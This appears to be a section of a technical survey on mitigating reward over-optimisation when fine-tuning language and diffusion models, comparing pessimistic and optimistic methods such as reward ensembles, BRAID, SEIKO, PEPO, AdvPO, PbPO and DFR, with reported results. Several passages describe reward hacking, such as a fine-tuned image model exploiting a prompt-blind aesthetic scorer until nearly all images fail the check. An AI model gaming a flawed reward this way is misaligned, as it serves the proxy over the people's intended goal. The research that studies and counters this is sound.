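Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran an early test on language models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds, then tried two pessimistic rules. One uses the lowest of the five rewards for each answer, and the other uses the average minus a multiple of the variance.

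Coste and colleagues used a setup like that of Gao and colleagues, with a reward model of 7 billion parameters in place of human raters. They also ran a version in which they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-n sampling, they saw no over-optimisation under either pessimistic rule, even when choosing among 12,500 answers. The ensembles' final scores beat the average for a single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. Averaging the five rewards also helped, but it still led to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy.

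Over-optimisation was harder to control with reinforcement learning. The pessimistic rules reduced it but didn't stop it until Coste and colleagues added a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times stronger, which lowered the final score considerably. The rule that takes the lowest reward helps only if at least one of the five models doesn't overestimate the answer.

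For diffusion models, the pessimistic counterpart of SEIKO is BRAID, from largely the same team. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Model-Based Optimization and Generative Modeling via Conservative Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, fine-tune on r̂ − ĝ with a KL penalty, so the target is

p(x) ∝ p_ref(x) exp((r̂(x) − ĝ(x))/α).

In the earlier example with a common, an uncommon and a rare protein design, SEIKO's bonus raised the rare design from 1% of samples to 20.3%. With the same numbers, BRAID would cut it to 0.004%.

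BRAID needs both a KL penalty and an uncertainty penalty. The KL penalty keeps the fine-tuned model's samples among those the pretrained model could produce, but many of those may be unlike anything in the labelled data. The uncertainty penalty discourages such samples, but it doesn't use what the pretrained model has learned about which designs are workable.

The tests used fixed datasets of DNA sequences, RNA sequences and images. The team removed the top 5% of DNA sequences and the top 40% of RNA sequences from the training data, to see whether the methods could produce better designs than any in that data. On all three tasks, BRAID's samples scored higher than those from fine-tuning on r̂ without the uncertainty penalty.

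However, the sequence experiments weren't completely offline. The team used up to 2,400 newly scored samples per method to choose when to stop training and how strong to make one version's penalty. A laboratory that couldn't take new measurements would have to guess these settings.

Pessimism can also work without a separate reward model. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) introduces PEPO, which splits the comparisons into separate parts and trains one language model on each with a cautious form of DPO. PEPO then combines the models by giving each answer the lowest probability that any of them gives it, apart from a correction for each prompt, so an answer needs support from every model. Suppose one model gives two answers 70% and 30% of the time, and another gives them 10% and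 90% of the time. The lowest probabilities are 10% and 30%, which become 25% and 75% after rescaling.

The theory explains why this helps. PEPO's guarantee depends on how well the data cover the good policy it is compared with. If that policy always gives an answer that makes up a tenth of the data, the coverage number is 10. DPO's guarantee depends on the worst-covered policy, so an answer that appears once in a million samples raises the number to a million, even if no good policy would give it.

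In the experiments, DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for a few epochs and then fell sharply, while PEPO's rose and levelled off. At their best epochs on AlpacaEval 2.0, PEPO won 76.1% of the time with a Llama model and 87.2% with a Mistral model, compared with 70.7% and 82.8% for the better of two other pessimistic forms of DPO. Barla and colleagues needed only two or three models in the ensemble, and adding more could hurt performance because each model had less data. The theorem requires far more models, 27 even with one prompt, ten possible answers and a 5% chance of failure.

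### How much pessimism?

Too much caution can also prevent improvement. Penalising every sample separately assumes the worst about all of them at once, even though there may be no single reward function that is that bad everywhere. Similarly, as noted earlier, separate optimistic bonuses add up to at least as much as a shared one.

AdvPO therefore looks for the one reward function in the confidence set that is worst for the policy as a whole. In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) build the set from the reward model's last-layer features, using the same ellipsoid that gives the linear upper confidence bound. They prove that AdvPO is less conservative than separate penalties.

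AdvPO also compares each policy with a set of reference answers, so the policy has to beat these answers under the worst reward function. In summarisation tests judged by GPT-4 with help from people, AdvPO beat PPO 75% of the time and lost 18%. Against a version with separate penalties, it won 67% and lost 30%.

Much of this advantage came from the reference answers. AdvPO beat a version of itself without them by 74% to 17%. When PPO also used the references, AdvPO won by a smaller margin, 55% to 39%, which is a better measure of what pessimism added. On dialogues, AdvPO won the same comparison by 35.5% to 25%. The version with separate penalties apparently had no references, so its defeat doesn't show which kind of pessimism is better.

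*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* fine-tunes the reward model itself to be pessimistic, so that a policy can maximise it greedily without a KL penalty. On film reviews and summaries, this did as well as or better than several existing methods, but the experiments used only fairly small language models.

### When errors correct themselves

Optimism protects against over-optimisation through the labels collected after fine-tuning, which correct both underestimates and overestimates of the reward. It gives no protection during fine-tuning, when the model moves towards overestimated samples, often faster than under greedy refitting.

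This requires labels to keep arriving. In the three-design example, B still has the highest optimistic score after four new labels. If the laboratory runs out of money then and releases the design with the highest score, it releases B, the worst of the three.

SEIKO's guarantee, like PURE's, covers only the average over all rounds, so some models along the way may be poor even if labelling continues as planned. With four rounds, an average shortfall of 0.1 would allow one model to fall short by 0.4 if the other three were perfect.

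Correction also requires that the class of reward functions include the true one. Suppose a protein's brightness depends on the strength of one property, measured from 0 to 1. Brightness is 0 at both ends and 1 in the middle, but the learner fits only straight lines. A straight line always reaches its maximum at an end, and the uncertainty around a fitted line is also largest at the ends, so the optimistic learner keeps labelling the ends. A flat line at 0 fits those labels perfectly, so the confidence set shrinks around it and the learner never finds out that the middle is brighter.

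Liu, Shi and Sun (2024) warn in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the learned reward for a language model can be systematically wrong in the same way if the pretrained features it uses can't express what people prefer.

Finally, the uncertainty has to be realistic for the samples the model moves towards. Zhang, Ton and their team found some encouraging evidence when they logged answers throughout PPO training and compared the learned reward with a larger gold model. The uncertainty from last-layer features grew as the gap between the two widened. The disagreement among three smaller reward models tracked the gap less well, especially on summaries. This is a harder test than a fixed collection of answers, but the policy was maximising the learned reward alone. An optimistic policy would also seek out answers with high uncertainty, and nobody measured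 how reliable the estimates are for those answers.

Experiments with repeated labelling support a modest version of the claim. Wolf and colleagues' four rounds of greedy refitting removed the collapse but left some over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues' formula may explain why. Under its assumptions, refitting offsets only the part of the loss that grows at an increasing rate as the model moves away from its starting point. It doesn't change the part proportional to distance, which includes the ordinary shrinkage of predicted gains when rewards are noisy.

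### Explore first, then release cautiously

A developer can use optimism to choose what to label and then pessimism to choose what to release. In the example, after 100 labels chosen optimistically, C has 97 labels, a mean of 0.79 and an uncertainty of 0.10. Its pessimistic score is 0.68, compared with 0.50 for A and 0.27 for B, so the laboratory releases C. Pessimism worked poorly for exploration, but it works well for the final choice because the labels now cover the best design.

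The closest test of this idea is PbPO, a method for language models by Jia (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization*. Each round has two parts:

1. A separate exploration policy looks for answers whose features differ from those of the previous round's model in the directions that the labels cover least. The label source compares one answer from each of the two.
2. The main policy maximises its lead over the previous round's model under the worst reward function in the confidence set. In practice, training alternates between improving the policy and changing the reward model to reduce the policy's lead, while still fitting the labels.

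How far a pessimistic policy can fall short of the best policy depends on the uncertainty about the best policy. The exploration policy explores where uncertainty is greatest, so the uncertainty about the best policy is at most that large. This maximum must shrink as labels arrive, for the same reason as in linear bandits. Jia proves that the total regret over K rounds is of order κd√K, where d is the number of features and κ grows exponentially with the range of rewards. The accompanying result on the number of labels guarantees only that some round produces a good model, without identifying which.

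Jia ran 300 rounds with 32 comparisons each, labelled by GPT-4. The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and mathematics.

| Method | Llama 2 7B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.4 | 63.6 |
| Online DPO | 50.8 | 67.2 |
| Online PPO | 49.9 | 67.6 |
| PbPO, one reward per answer | 57.1 | 71.8 |
| PbPO, one reward per token | 57.6 | 72.4 |

Jia also removed each part in turn from the Llama version. Final accuracy was lower without the exploration policy and much lower without the worst-case reward. So both parts seem to matter, and pessimism mattered more.

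These results don't establish whether optimism protects against over-optimisation. PbPO's exploration policy seeks uncertainty and ignores predicted reward, so it isn't optimistic. The benchmarks also measure accuracy, not whether the learned reward diverges from the true reward.

Liu and colleagues similarly explore only to gain information, before applying pessimism. They choose the most informative comparisons by maximising the determinant of a matrix much like Σ in the linear bandit, and then compute a pessimistic policy. With T labels, the policy's shortfall shrinks as 1/√T, apart from logarithmic factors.

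For diffusion models, the obvious experiment would be to run SEIKO for several rounds, then do one last update with BRAID's objective. The two methods use the same kinds of uncertainty estimate, so the switch only reverses the sign of the uncertainty term and needs no extra labels. There appears to be no published test of this combination.

### When the label source is wrong

All of this concerns errors in predicting the label source's scores. More labels don't correct errors in the source itself, so the confidence set shrinks around the source's flawed scores.

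Suppose the laboratory has a fourth design, D, which is useless but interferes with the test, so its readings average 0.95. By chance, its first four labels average only 0.55. Greedy refitting starts with B, moves to A and never returns to D. Pessimism also stays with A. The optimistic learner gives D a score of 1.05 and switches to it after two labels for B. Of the 100 new labels, 97 go to D, three to B and none to C.

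By then, a pessimistic final choice would also pick D. The pessimistic method had avoided D only because D was unfamiliar, and the laboratory now has over a hundred labels for D and almost no uncertainty about how it scores on the test.

Optimism therefore finds flaws in the label source sooner. This can be useful if someone examines the samples by other means, because the laboratory then learns early that its test is unreliable, but otherwise the flaw determines the result.

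The aesthetic predictor used in the image experiments has this kind of flaw, since it ignores prompts. BRAID's evaluation therefore used a vision-language model to check whether each image contained the requested object, and set the score to zero if the object was missing. The table shows the results of fine-tuning Stable Diffusion without the uncertainty penalty.

| Checkpoint | Average adjusted score | Images that failed the check |
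|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 5.79 | 0 of 400 |
| First | 6.23 | 0 of 400 |
| Second | 6.87 | 0 of 400 |
| Third | 6.48 | 50 of 400 |
| Fourth | 0.20 | 389 of 400 |

The 11 images that passed at the last checkpoint had an average aesthetic score of about 7.3, well above the pretrained model's, so the aesthetic scores alone would not have revealed the collapse.

BRAID largely avoided this, although its uncertainty estimate doesn't take prompts into account. Pessimism probably kept the model away from the bad images because they were unlike the labelled photographs. New labels would have removed that protection, because the aesthetic predictor gives such images high scores. SEIKO did collect new labels from the same predictor, and its images matched their prompts poorly in the tests by Kang and colleagues.

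### Partial remedies

A KL penalty limits the damage from a flawed label source. A sample overrated by 0.3 gets about 20 times the weight it should have when α = 0.1, but only 1.35 times when α = 1. The penalty also reduces the effect of real improvements in the same way, since it doesn't distinguish them from errors.

Better labels can address the cause of over-optimisation, but only if they don't share the bias that needs correcting. Liu and colleagues choose which annotator to ask as well as which answers to compare. Their model gives each annotator a reliability for each subject. When one answer's reward is one point higher than the other's, an annotator with a reliability of 1 picks the better answer 73% of the time, and one with a reliability of 3 picks it 95% of the time. Choosing the more reliable annotator therefore reduces the number of labels needed. But Liu and colleagues assume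 that all annotators judge by the same underlying reward, so their method can't correct a bias that annotators share, such as a liking for confident answers.

A second label source with different weaknesses can help more. One example is the vision-language check in the BRAID experiments, which was used only for evaluation. Adding it to the labels during training would penalise images that don't match the prompt, but it still wouldn't detect that every picture of a dog had the same background.

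Regularisers on the whole output distribution address that gap. Passaro and colleagues propose a set of them for diffusion and flow models, under the name DFR. (Flow models also turn noise into samples gradually, but usually without adding randomness along the way.) DFR keeps the usual KL penalty on the path from noise to sample and adds a term that depends on the finished samples. In one version, each image receives

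λ × (average distance to the model's other images − average distance to the pretrained model's images).

The first part rewards an image for differing from the model's other images, and the second penalises it for straying from what the pretrained model would produce. The distances use the image model's own internal representation, so they need no extra network.

The team fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to place objects correctly and to render text. A stronger KL penalty preserved more diversity, but when the penalty was too strong, the model did not reach the target reward. At a score of 0.96 on the object task, diversity was 0.174 with the KL penalty alone and between 0.193 and 0.225 with DFR. The pretrained model's diversity was 0.302, so DFR prevented only part of the loss. DFR made each training step take 3% to 9% longer.

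DFR doesn't correct the reward, so a model can still produce varied images that all exploit the same flaw in the label source. Passaro and colleagues also note that staying close to the pretrained model preserves its biases along with its diversity. For an optimistic learner, the pull towards familiar images also works against exploration.

### Exploring in front of users

The quality of an exploratory sample is still uncertain. A bad protein in a test tube wastes a measurement, but a bad chatbot answer to a question about a medicine can harm the person who asked.

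Regret bounds don't capture this well because they concern averages. One dangerous answer in 10,000 hardly changes the average reward. A KL penalty doesn't exclude such answers if the reference model sometimes gives them. The updates can also be large. If SEIKO updated a chatbot the way it updated the protein model in the earlier example, a fifth of users would get the kind of answer the chatbot's developers knew least about.

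PbPO's separate exploration policy suggests a way to reduce this risk. Paid raters could see the exploratory answers while users see only those of the cautious main policy. Jia's regret bound already counts only the main policy's answers. However, raters may miss problems that users would notice, such as advice that sounds sensible but fails in practice.
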